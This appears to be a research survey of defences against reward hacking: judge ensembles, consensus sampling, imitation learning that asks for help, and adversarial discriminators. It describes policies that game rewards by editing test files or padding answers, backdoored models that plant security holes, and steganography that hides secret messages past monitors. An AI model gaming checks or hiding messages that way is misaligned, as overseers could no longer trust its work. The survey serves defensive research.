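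Shared errors do more harm as the search gets larger. Suppose a developer samples K outputs and keeps the one with the highest mean score. If the errors are normally distributed and the mean score's error has variance v, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average. If half of each judge's error variance is shared, even an unlimited number of judges can only halve the variance from that of a single judge. Squaring the number of candidates cancels that reduction, so the bound for unlimited judges at 1,024 candidates equals the bound for a single judge at 32. The bound applies when the distribution of the judges' errors stays the same throughout the search. Reinforcement learning can break that condition because the policy moves towards outputs on which the errors are larger.

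Afrin and Shihab then compared six rules for combining five reward models. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each school mathematics problem, and each rule picked one of them. Of the 120 test problems, 44 had at least one correct answer among the 32. The best single judge picked a correct answer for 9 problems and the mean for 12. The minimum, the variance penalty, and a rule that weighted the judges according to their error covariance each did so for 13. None of these differences from the mean was statistically significant.

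The test was too small to rule out modest differences between rules, especially as the model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time. It did detect a benefit from using an ensemble, since the five judges together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge, and the scores of the answers they picked were less inflated. Eisenstein and colleagues had similar results, so a developer probably gains more from finding better judges than from refining the rule.

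### Measuring the shared error

When no answer key exists, researchers often treat a stronger judge's scores as correct and measure the panel's errors against them. But if the stronger judge is noisy, its mistakes shift every panel member's apparent error by the same amount, which looks just like an error the panel shares.

Afrin and Shihab correct for noise in the reference scores by using two reference judges whose mistakes are independent. They compute the panel's apparent errors against each reference, then take the covariance between the two sets of errors. Each reference's noise appears in only one set, so it drops out of the covariance. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, one noisy reference gave an estimate of 1.626 and a pair gave 0.623.

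Finding such a pair is difficult. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families that were not in the panel. Their scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where a developer has no answer key. Turning these measurements into a guarantee also takes a lot of data. With 80 pairs of mathematics answers, the guaranteed limit on error was too loose to be useful, and Afrin and Shihab estimate that a precise limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

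### Choosing training data by disagreement

Disagreement might still identify prompts worth training on. To test this, Afrin and Shihab used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They trained one version of the policy on the prompts where the judges disagreed most, and another on the same number of random prompts. For both versions, they used the ensemble's mean score to determine which answer in each pair was better.

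A judge from outside the ensemble gave the first version higher scores in all three paired runs, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The average gain was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so the experiment found no reliable benefit. With only three runs, the exact test that the researchers used cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.25, even if every run favours the same version. They describe the experiment as underpowered and do not conclude that the method has no effect.

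In an earlier experiment from 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving also found that choosing examples by ensemble uncertainty did no better than choosing at random. Both experiments used disagreement to select ordinary training data, not to search for adversarial examples.

### Treating the reward as a distribution

The three rules began as separate heuristics, and the developer had to tune λ. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive all three from one formula. They replace the single score with a probability distribution over possible rewards. For an ensemble, this distribution gives each judge's score equal probability.

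They then imagine an adversary who can shift probability towards the lower values. The adversary pays for this at a rate of β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the shifted distribution is from the original. After the adversary has made the most damaging choice, the output's reward is

r̃ = −β log E[ e^(−r/β) ]

A very large β penalises shifting probability so heavily that r̃ stays close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty disappears and r̃ approaches the minimum. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, r̃ is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

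The variance penalty breaks down when β is small. For output B at β = 1, the full formula gives 1.34 and the variance penalty gives a similar 1.26. At β = 0.1, the formula gives 0.41, but λ is now 5 and the variance penalty gives −10.8. No judge scored B below 0.3, so the scores don't justify such a low reward. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as a default for small ensembles, because a few scores provide little information about the distribution's shape beyond its mean and variance. With five judges, even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%.

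The same paper also derives a second formula from a Bayesian argument, β log E[ e^(r/β) ], which raises the reward of uncertain outputs and would give B a reward of 3.39 at β = 1. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a reason to lower a reward. The argument for the cautious formula is that training pushes a policy toward outputs that the judges overrate, so a high but disputed score is more likely to be a mistake than it would be for an ordinary output.

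The paper contains no experiments, and its formula gives C a reward of 4 at every value of β. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), Millidge objects more broadly that developers use a distribution because they don't know the true reward, but they then need to know how uncertain to be, and they don't know that either. An ensemble's spread is a poor measure of that uncertainty when its members share their errors.

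### Applying the minimum to policies

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) use the worst-case rule without training any reward models. Their method, PEPO, splits the preference data into equal parts and trains a separate DPO policy on each. Each policy implies a reward for every answer, based on how much training raised or lowered that answer's probability. Apart from a correction for each prompt, taking the lowest of these rewards amounts to weighting an answer by the lowest probability any policy gives it.

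The method draws an answer from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives that answer, divided by the probability the first policy gives it. If the first policy gives an answer a probability of 5% and another gives it 0.1%, the lowest of any policy, the method keeps the answer about one time in fifty. It therefore needs more attempts on prompts where the policies disagree.

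Barla and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with a finite number of prompts and answers, PEPO can compete with a good policy as long as the preference data cover what that policy does. Ordinary DPO lacks this guarantee because answers that the data hardly cover can mislead it. PEPO also improved on DPO in tests with models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. Training on separate data makes PEPO's ensemble members more independent than Coste and colleagues' proxies, but it would not remove a bias shared by all the labels, such as a preference for long answers.

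### When a cautious starting policy hacks more

Developers can also be cautious before reinforcement learning begins by keeping the policy close to a reference model during preference training, which has the same aim as a KL penalty. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this can backfire. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at three levels of conservatism, which is how strongly training pulls the policy towards the reference model. They then trained each version further on the mean score of three small reward models, and used accuracy on school mathematics as the gold reward.

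They measure hacking damage by adding up, over the whole run, the amounts by which the proxy reward exceeds accuracy, with each measured relative to its starting value. Damage rose from 31.1 at the lowest level of conservatism to 43.0 at the middle level and 145.8 at the highest. Disagreement among the reward models also rose, from 1.80 to 2.09.

The measurements give little support to the proposed explanation that a conservative policy writes less varied answers, which leaves it in a narrow region where the reward models are unreliable. The three policies' word choices were almost equally varied before the second stage, and the most conservative policy's became slightly more varied during it. Its answers were also closer to the reward models' training data than the other policies' were.

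The damage figures are also fragile. The gap was negative for most of training and reached about −3 million in the least conservative run, which suggests that the method was dividing by a starting value close to zero. The conservatism setting also changed the strength of the KL penalty in the second stage, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the first stage. With only three settings, damage would rise with conservatism by chance one time in six.

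The study is a reason to test the usual assumption that a conservative start is safer, but it does not disprove that assumption. It also isn't evidence against cautious aggregation, because Sahoo and colleagues trained all three policies on the mean of the reward models' scores. They did not try the minimum or a variance penalty, either of which would have lowered the reward for outputs on which the reward models disagreed.

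### Drawing the judges at random

Every rule so far uses the same judges throughout training, which gives the policy time to learn their weaknesses. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design*, Millidge suggests drawing a random subset of judges from a large ensemble for each episode (one attempt at a task). The policy then cannot tailor an attempt to the judges that will score it, and no judge scores it for long. Millidge presents the idea as speculation and has not tested it.

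What the draw hides depends on how the developer combines the scores. Reinforcement learning raises average reward, so over many episodes the policy responds to the average of an output's reward across all possible draws. If the developer takes the mean of the drawn judges' scores, that average equals the mean of the whole ensemble. Drawing two of the three judges in the example still gives B an average of 2.6 and A 2.0. The random draw reduces the compute needed for scoring and adds noise, but it doesn't change what the policy is rewarded for.

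Taking the minimum instead puts A ahead, with an average of 1.93 across the three pairs of judges. B averages 1.37, because one pair gives it a minimum of 3.5 and the other two give it 0.3. Combining a random draw with the minimum is thus a milder form of the worst-case rule, and it does not require running every judge.

A larger example uses the hard puzzle from earlier, where the starting model edits the tests on 1% of attempts and solves the puzzle on 0.1%, and β is 0.1. Suppose 20 judges each accept or reject an attempt. All 20 accept honest solutions, and the hack fools 15. The table shows what the optimal policy would do under each rule.

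| Rule | Hack's average reward | Attempts that hack | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of judges that accept, from all 20 or a random subset | 0.75 | 44% | 54% |
| Reward of 1 only if three random judges all accept | 0.40 | 2% | 93% |
| Reward of 1 only if all 20 accept | 0 | Under 0.1% | 96% |

Three randomly chosen judges work nearly as well as all 20, because the hack only has to receive clearly less reward than honest work. But these figures describe the end point of training, which a real run may not reach. At the start, the model hacks ten times as often as it solves the puzzle, so hacking still yields about four times as much total reward. A policy that explores too little could settle on the hack before it finds the honest solution often enough to learn from it.

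If the hack fools all 20 judges, it earns a reward of 1 from every possible draw, and the optimal policy goes back to hacking on about 90% of attempts. The list-formatted answers and padded summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments were hacks of this kind. Millidge proposes adding expensive audits of a small random share of episodes, including those that every judge approved.

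## Withholding outputs on which models disagree

A judge cannot catch a fault that doesn't show in the output. For example, a model can hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture or paragraph (steganography) or plant a security hole in a long program. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) cites proofs that neither people nor AI systems can reliably detect such faults by inspecting the output alone. It proposes consensus sampling, which uses an ensemble of generating models instead of judges and runs when the system answers a prompt, not during training. The method compares how likely each model was to write an output and withholds it if too few of them were likely to write it.

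### How consensus sampling works

The developer has k models and chooses two numbers: s, the number of models that they are counting on to be safe, and R, the maximum number of rounds. They do not need to know which models are the safe ones. For each prompt, the algorithm then does the following:

1. It picks one of the k models at random, and that model writes a candidate answer.
2. It computes the probability that each of the k models gives to exactly that candidate. For a language model, this is the product of the probabilities of the tokens.
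3. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the mean of the s lowest of these values divided by the mean of all k.
4. If it rejects the candidate, it starts again. After R rejections it abstains, which means that it returns no answer.

Suppose a user asks three models for a short program. Models A and B are safe, but an attacker has trained model C to insert a backdoor. Suppose also that only three programs are possible and that s is 2.

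| Program | A | B | C | Mean of all three | Mean of the two lowest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, version 1 | 60% | 40% | 5% | 35% | 22.5% | 64% |
| Clean, version 2 | 39.99% | 59.99% | 5% | 35% | 22.5% | 64% |
| Backdoored | 0.01% | 0.01% | 90% | 30% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

A plain mixture, which returns the output of a randomly chosen model, would return the backdoored program 30% of the time. With five rounds, consensus sampling returns it about 0.02% of the time and abstains about 5% of the time. The rates differ because one model is enough to make the mean of all three probabilities high, but it cannot raise the mean of the two lowest.

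This calculation does not depend on what the program does. To insert the backdoor reliably, C has to give backdoored programs a much higher probability than A and B do, and that difference is visible even to someone who cannot see the backdoor.

The developer has to compute the probabilities by running the models, rather than rely on probabilities that the models report. If C could report 0.01% for a program that it writes 90% of the time, all three models would seem to agree and the algorithm would always accept.

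### What the guarantee covers

Let U be any set of harmful outputs, and call the probability that a model's answer falls in U that model's risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that

risk of consensus sampling ≤ R × (mean risk of the s safest models)

This is what being competitive with the safest models means. The bound holds because, in any one round, the chance of drawing and accepting a particular output is exactly the mean of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it. That mean cannot exceed the output's mean probability under any s of the models, including the s safest. R rounds can multiply the risk by at most R, so the limit in the example is 5 × 0.01%, or 0.05%.

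The guarantee holds for every prompt and every possible U, so nobody has to define harm in advance. The s safest models can also differ from one harm to another. But multiplying by R makes the limit useful only for harms that safe models hardly ever produce. In a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, 2025), Adam Kalai said the method is a poor fit for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. If today's models have a 5% chance of being jailbroken, a limit ten times as high is of little use. Some jailbreaks also work on many models at once, whereas an attacker relying on a backdoor would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models.

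Flaws that the models share defeat the method in the same way. If A had the same backdoor as C and behaved identically, the two lowest probabilities for the backdoored program would be 0.01% and 90%, and about 82% of the answers the algorithm returned would contain the backdoor. Setting s to 1 would restore the protection, because only B's low probability would count, but the algorithm would abstain 59% of the time after five rounds. The correlated errors of judges suggest that models also share ordinary mistakes, which would get through even without an attacker.

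Allowing more rounds (a larger R) makes abstention rarer but raises the upper limit on risk. If Z is the chance that a round produces an accepted answer, which is 45% in the original example, the algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for the worst possible choice of safe models, no other method using the same probabilities can lower either risk or abstention without raising the other.

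The limit on risk holds for any s, but the limit on abstention requires that most of the models are safe and that the safe models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. With two safe models out of three, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most (1 − overlap/2)^R. A and B have an overlap of 0.8, so C can raise the chance of abstaining after five rounds from 5% to at most about 8%, by giving both clean programs a probability of zero. If s were 1, C could make the algorithm abstain every time.

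Each answer can also leak hidden information, up to log₂(R + 1) bits. With R = 5 rounds, that is about 2.6 bits, so an attacker would need at least 26 answers to pass on a 67-bit secret. The guarantee applies to one prompt at a time, so it does not prevent these leaks from adding up. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the copyright method that consensus sampling derives from, and proves that a model can meet that method's standard and still enable verbatim copying.

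### Two small experiments

Kalai and colleagues first tested the algorithm on random 64-bit strings. One safe source generated strings uniformly, another slightly favoured 1s, and an unsafe source fixed up to 16 bits to encode a secret. Consensus sampling suppressed long secrets much more strongly than short ones. It can do little about a one-bit secret, because a safe source produces the right bit half the time by chance.

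The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images as tokens. For each of 30 prompts, an unsafe source hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in its images. The images looked ordinary, but a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of them. A plain mixture of this source and two ordinary ones would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and it abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

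With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12%. The set-up was also favourable. The unsafe source was easy to spot because it gave a probability of one to its own image and zero to everything else. The two safe sources were the same model, so their overlap was complete. With complete overlap, theory predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, which is consistent with the results. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works, but it does not test whether separately trained models would overlap enough for it to be usable.

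### How much do safe models overlap?

In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), Vyas, Kakade and Barak provide the best evidence on overlap. They split a dataset in two so that each copyrighted work appeared in only one half, and trained a model on each half. Their combined model gives each output a probability proportional to the lower of the two models' probabilities, so it is very unlikely to reproduce a work that only one model has memorised.

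Vyas and colleagues' two language models, with 350 million parameters each, had an average disagreement of 0.228 bits per token, which corresponds to an overlap of about 85%. If they disagreed by that much on every token of a 100-token answer, the overlap for the whole answer would be about one in seven million, and consensus sampling could need millions of rounds. This estimate is pessimistic, because the overlap for a whole answer can be higher than the product of the overlaps for its tokens. For example, Kalai and colleagues note that a good model tends to continue the punctuation style an answer began with, even if it would not have chosen that style itself. But they accept that overlap may shrink exponentially with length. Vyas and colleagues' models also had the same design and training method, and models from different developers would probably overlap less.

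Choosing models trained in different ways makes them less likely to share a backdoor, but also less likely to word a good answer in the same way.

One response is to accept candidates more readily. Kalai and colleagues describe multiplying the chance of acceptance by 2^L, up to a maximum of one, which also raises the limit on risk by the same factor. Vyas and colleagues needed a similar allowance of 500 bits in their image experiment. With it, their method removed only 3.5% of images, and none of the 2,000 they sampled from the result copied a protected picture. A safe model would reproduce a given picture exactly with a probability far below 2^−7000, which remains negligible when multiplied by 2^500. But the chance that a safe model's image happens to encode a particular 67-bit number is about 2^−67, so an allowance of 500 bits would leave no guarantee against it.

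It may be better to design the system so that the models' outputs overlap. Yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and short factual answers leave little room for differences in wording. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest that large models could give short hints to a small model that is unlikely to hide anything, and the small model could write the text. They have not tested this. Later work on copyright protection made combining models more practical. The method in *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) balances two models' probabilities as it writes, and it reproduced substantially less memorised text than Vyas and colleagues' method.

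### When an adversary controls the unsafe models

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026), first released in December 2025, presents a variant of consensus sampling designed to remove abstention altogether. The paper assumes that an adversary fully controls the unsafe models and can coordinate them. Consensus sampling's limit on risk already holds in this case, but the adversary can still cause more abstentions by giving good answers very low probabilities.

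Their algorithm runs the same R rounds and records the rejected candidates. If every round fails, it shortlists the s candidates that came closest to acceptance. For each one, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models gave it, and it returns the candidate with the largest total. This is meant to ignore the low probabilities that an adversary may have assigned.

In the example, with three models and s = 2, the total is just the highest single probability, which is 90% for the backdoored program and about 60% for the clean ones. So the algorithm picks the backdoored program whenever it reaches the shortlist. If the algorithm records repeated candidates separately, this happens in about a quarter of the cases where all five rounds fail, which raises the overall risk from 0.02% to about 1.3%. Cui and colleagues' proof treats the added risk as negligible because failure becomes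 rare as R grows, but with little overlap, failure would remain common at any practical R.

They tested both methods with probabilities based on three Qwen models and simulated the unsafe models by perturbing these. The table shows where the final answers came from.

| Unsafe models | Method | Safe model | Unsafe model | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority | Consensus sampling | 20% | 8% | 72% |
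| A minority | Variant | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Colluding | Consensus sampling | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| Colluding | Variant | 68% | 32% | 0% |

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* presents this as a large gain in safety because it counts an abstention as a failure to be safe. The variant returned about twice as many answers from unsafe models as consensus sampling did. But under collusion, 68% of the answers it returned came from safe models, compared with about 9% for consensus sampling. Which method is preferable depends on whether a missing answer is worse than a harmful one. The experiment recorded which model wrote each answer but not whether the answer was harmful, so it does not test the risk that consensus sampling limits.

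Both methods need output probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Cui and colleagues suggest asking each model to score the candidates instead. That would turn the models into judges, so they could miss a hidden message, and a compromised model could give any score. Even with full access, the right probability can be hard to compute. Vyas and colleagues could not calculate it for a finished image, because their models can reach the same image by many routes. A language model that reasons privately before answering poses the same problem, since many lines of reasoning can lead to one answer.

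### Asking a person instead of abstaining

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) is an earlier theoretical proposal in which an AI system uses disagreement among its hypotheses to decide when to ask for help. The system learns to act as a human demonstrator would, in a world where mistakes cannot be undone. It weights a large set of hypotheses about the demonstrator's behaviour by how well each has predicted the demonstrator's past choices. At each step, it takes the highest-weighted hypotheses and gives every action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. When the hypotheses disagree, these minimums add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks the demonstrator to choose.

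If one leading hypothesis gives the only two possible actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives them 40% and 60%, the system uses the lower probability for each action. It takes the first action 40% of the time, takes the second 30% of the time and asks for help the remaining 30%. Taking the minimum is similar to consensus sampling with s = 1. If at least one of the leading hypotheses is correct, the system is no more likely to take any given action on its own than the demonstrator would be.

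Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The system began with about half a million hypotheses and ran for 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which called for a recommendation. It asked for help an average of 487 times per run over 20 runs, and no client left.

The paper proves that the system queries the demonstrator less and less often, and that events that would be very unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the system. But the limits are extremely loose. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, the limit on a measure of total querying is around 10⁵⁰ for the restaurant example. The proofs also assume that one hypothesis describes the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. Consensus sampling avoids that assumption but needs models that are already safe.

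Later theory develops both parts of the idea. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) studies when a learner with a supervisor can provably avoid irreparable mistakes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) derives a bound on the probability of harm by considering every hypothesis that is still plausible.

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), Cohen's post about the paper, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned how many requests for help the imitator would need. Suppose there are N hypotheses, only one of which is right, and N decisions. On one decision, all the wrong hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a different wrong hypothesis objects to the right action. The system cannot tell these situations apart, so it has to ask every time. The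 number of requests then grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses, which could be astronomical for a large neural network.

Cohen replied that such a perfectly spaced series of objections was implausible, because harmful hypotheses' objections would tend to fall at the same few important moments, and one request for help could then expose many of these hypotheses. Christiano answered that a competent harmful hypothesis would avoid moments when the system was likely to ask for help, and they did not settle the matter.

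In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano also asked whether waiting is always safe. Refusing to return a picture does little damage, but a system operating machinery or responding to an attack may cause harm by stopping. If many systems use the same rule, they might all stop at once.

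## Training a discriminator on examples of good work

A discriminator learns from demonstrations, which are examples of good work, so the developer does not have to define good work or foresee the hacks. Unlike a fixed ensemble, it keeps learning as the policy changes. The hacks it catches depend on the demonstrations and on which of their properties it compares.

### The game between generator and discriminator

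The method comes from image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues trained two neural networks together. The generator turned random noise into pictures. The discriminator received a mixture of real and generated pictures and estimated the probability that each was real. The researchers compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, with each side's progress forcing the other to improve.

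Let ρ(x) be the probability of an output x among the real examples, and π(x) its probability under the generator. The discriminator gives x a score D(x) between 0 and 1, and its training minimises the loss

L = − E_ρ[ log D(x) ] − E_π[ log(1 − D(x)) ]

The first term is large when real examples get low scores, and the second when generated outputs get high scores. The generator's training pushes the same loss up.

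A single output x contributes −ρ log D − π log(1 − D) to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives ρ/D = π/(1 − D), and therefore

D(x) = ρ(x) / (ρ(x) + π(x))

If the discriminator receives equal numbers of real and generated outputs, its best score for an output is the fraction of that output's copies that are real. When the generator matches the real examples exactly, every score is one half. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this exact match is the only solution to the game between generator and discriminator, and that training reaches it if both have unlimited capacity and the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. They said that the proofs do not apply to actual networks. In practice, a generator that trains for too long between discriminator updates can end up producing the same few outputs over and over.

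### From pictures to sequences of actions

The image generator learns from the derivatives of the discriminator's score with respect to each pixel, since changing a pixel slightly changes the score slightly. This does not work for text, because words cannot be varied continuously. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it needs only the score.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, combined the game with reinforcement learning to control simulated bodies. Their policy had recordings of an expert but received no reward from the task itself. The simplest way to use such recordings is to predict the expert's action in each situation, but small errors then carry the policy into situations that the recordings never cover, where it makes larger ones. Ho and Ermon instead repeated three steps:

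1. The policy acts, and the researchers record each situation together with the action it took.
2. The discriminator trains to tell these pairs from the expert's.
3. The policy takes a small reinforcement learning step towards pairs that the discriminator attributes to the expert.

Here ρ and π describe how often each pair occurs over a whole run. An action that leads somewhere the expert never goes therefore reduces the policy's later reward.

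On nine control tasks, the adversarial method almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while direct imitation never got above 60%. Direct imitation needed fewer recordings on one task, reaching for a target. The adversarial method needed about as much practice in the simulator as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward.

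### How the score for cheating changes

Language models rarely repeat a long output word for word, so it is more useful to apply the formula to a feature of the output, such as whether the policy edited the tests. ρ is then the share of demonstrations that have the feature, and π is the share of policy outputs that have it. For example, if the feature is cheating and 10% of the demonstrations involve cheating, ρ is 0.1.

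| Policy's cheating rate | Score for cheating | Score for honest work |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.48 |

Suppose 10% of the demonstrations contain cheating. When the policy cheats 90% of the time, cheating scores 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and honest work scores 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, which gives the policy a strong incentive to stop cheating. The advantage of honest work shrinks as the policy cheats less, and disappears when it cheats 10% of the time. Below 10%, cheating scores higher than honest work, because it is more common in the demonstrations than in the policy's output. A perfect discriminator would therefore train the policy to cheat exactly as often as cheating appears in the demonstrations.

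The pressure away from cheating when it is common is much stronger than the pressure towards it when it is rare. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the push on the odds of cheating is c(1 − c) times the difference between the two scores, where c is the cheating rate. The push is 0.072 away from cheating at a rate of 90%, but only 0.004 towards it at a rate of 1%, because a policy that rarely cheats rarely gets the higher score.

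### Adding a discriminator to a verifier

Damani and colleagues call their method VARL, short for verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning. Its reward is

R = (1 if the output passes the verifier, otherwise 0) × D(φ(y), x)

where x is the prompt, y is the output and φ(y) is the part or summary of the output that the discriminator receives. The discriminator starts as a copy of the same language model as the policy, with an added layer that produces the score. It trains only on policy outputs that pass the verifier, because its score makes no difference to the others.

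Damani and colleagues show why it matters that the reward is D itself and not a logarithm, which earlier adversarial methods often used. Suppose the reward for a passing output were the log-odds, log(D / (1 − D)). At a cheating rate of 90%, a hack would receive −2.2 and an honest solution 2.2, so passing outputs would average about −1.8. An output that failed the verifier would receive zero, so the policy could raise its average reward by failing more often. D is never negative, so a passing output never receives less than a failing one. D also never exceeds 1, which keeps training steadier than a reward with no upper limit.

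They tested VARL on three tasks.

| Task | Demonstrations | Verifier | What the discriminator compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | Programmers' own fixes | Unit tests | The fixed program, without the reasoning |
| Writing stories | Popular stories from Reddit | An AI judge that compares each story with a human one | A short structured description |
| Number puzzle | Solutions by o4-mini, 10% of them hacks | A test file that the policy can edit | The two returned files |

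In the bug-fixing task, training on both the unit tests and the discriminator raised the share of programs that the policy fixed from 50% to 65%, and its edits closely matched the programmers' edits in size. Training on the unit tests alone achieved similar accuracy, but the policy learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions in its prompt not to. Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small but did not improve accuracy.

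For stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the verifier during training, and GPT-5.5 did the final evaluation. The policy's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the verifier alone gave a slightly higher win rate but made the stories much more alike. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. A judge that rewards each story separately cannot penalise this sameness, but the discriminator can, because a tone that is much more common in the policy's stories than in human ones helps to identify the policy's work.

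### The puzzle with a flawed verifier

On the number puzzle, VARL cut hacking to 1%, compared with more than 96% under KL penalties. The policy, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, went from solving about 20% of the puzzles to about 60%, nearly as many as a policy trained directly on the gold reward. The comparison tested only KL coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, so a much stronger penalty might have reduced hacking, though the policy would probably have learned less.

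Hacking rose around step 30 of the run, then fell back almost to zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that hacks had to become common before the discriminator could recognise them as the policy's work.

The formula supports this explanation. Suppose that early in training 10% of the policy's passing outputs are hacks, so that hacks and honest solutions both score 0.5. If cheating almost always passes but honest attempts pass only 20% of the time, the average reward per attempt is about 0.5 for cheating and 0.1 for honest work. With a perfect discriminator, honest work would become the better strategy only once hacks made up about 61% of passing outputs. That threshold drops to about 21% if honest attempts succeed 60% of the time. The discriminator therefore becomes more effective as the policy gets better at the task, and a policy that could never solve the puzzles would gain nothing by giving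 up cheating.

The same calculation predicts more hacking at the end of training than the 1% that Damani and colleagues observed. Several features of the experiment could explain the difference. The discriminator trained partly on stored past outputs, so early hacks continued to count against cheating after the policy had mostly stopped. The pressure to return to cheating is also weak when cheating is rare, and training lasted only about 117 steps (one pass through 15,000 puzzles at 128 per step). Nobody has shown whether hacking would return in a longer run.

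The size of the improvement also depends on how much hacking there is to prevent. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) reports little tampering with the test file in a version of the same puzzle. The paper attributes the difference to Damani and colleagues' initial training on demonstrations that included cheating. In its runs, the verifier alone gave a score of 0.858, and multiplying the verifier's output by a discriminator's score gave 0.854. When the policy is not hacking, a discriminator may add computation with little benefit.

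### Multiplying or adding the rewards

A training setup could also add the verifier's result and the discriminator's score instead of multiplying them. The table compares the two methods at a cheating rate of 90%, assuming the discriminator scores an honest wrong answer as highly as an honest right one.

| Output | Verifier | Discriminator | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
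| Hack | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Honest wrong answer | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

If the verifier's and discriminator's rewards are multiplied, a policy that solves one puzzle in five earns an average of 0.18 from honest attempts and 0.1 from hacks. If the rewards are added, both average 1.1, because the hack keeps its full reward from the verifier and the discriminator's penalty in this example is only large enough to cancel the hack's advantage.

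Damani and colleagues found the same pattern in training. Multiplying (also called gating) worked clearly better on the puzzle, where a hack is easy to learn and easy for the discriminator to spot. The choice made little difference on bug fixing, because small edits look more like human fixes without being any less likely to pass. With multiplying, the developer also doesn't need to choose a weight for the discriminator, and an output gets no reward for resemblance unless it passes.

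### A music model that repeated safe chords

Adding the rewards can still work when another part of the reward limits how much the policy gains from a high discriminator score. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, used a method called GAPT to train a model to accompany a live melody with chords. The model has to choose each chord before it receives the next note.

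The main reward was the average score of an ensemble of eight reward models that assessed how well the chords fitted the melody. The policy still learned to hack this reward by repeating a few simple chords that fit almost any tune. A separate rule penalised playing the same chord more than four times in a row, but it did not stop the policy from alternating between two chords.

Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that learned to tell the policy's chord sequences from those in collections of pop and folk songs. They added −log(1 − D) to each sequence's other rewards, where D is the discriminator's output. They compared versions of the model on melodies held back from training, measuring harmony (the share of the time that the melody note belongs to the chord) and diversity (roughly the number of distinct patterns among the chord sequences).

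| Accompaniment | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of songs only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| The original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the variety that reinforcement learning had removed without making harmony worse. On a collection of songs not used in training, diversity rose from 8.0 to 11.3 and harmony from 0.447 to 0.470. Diversity also rose when the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds.

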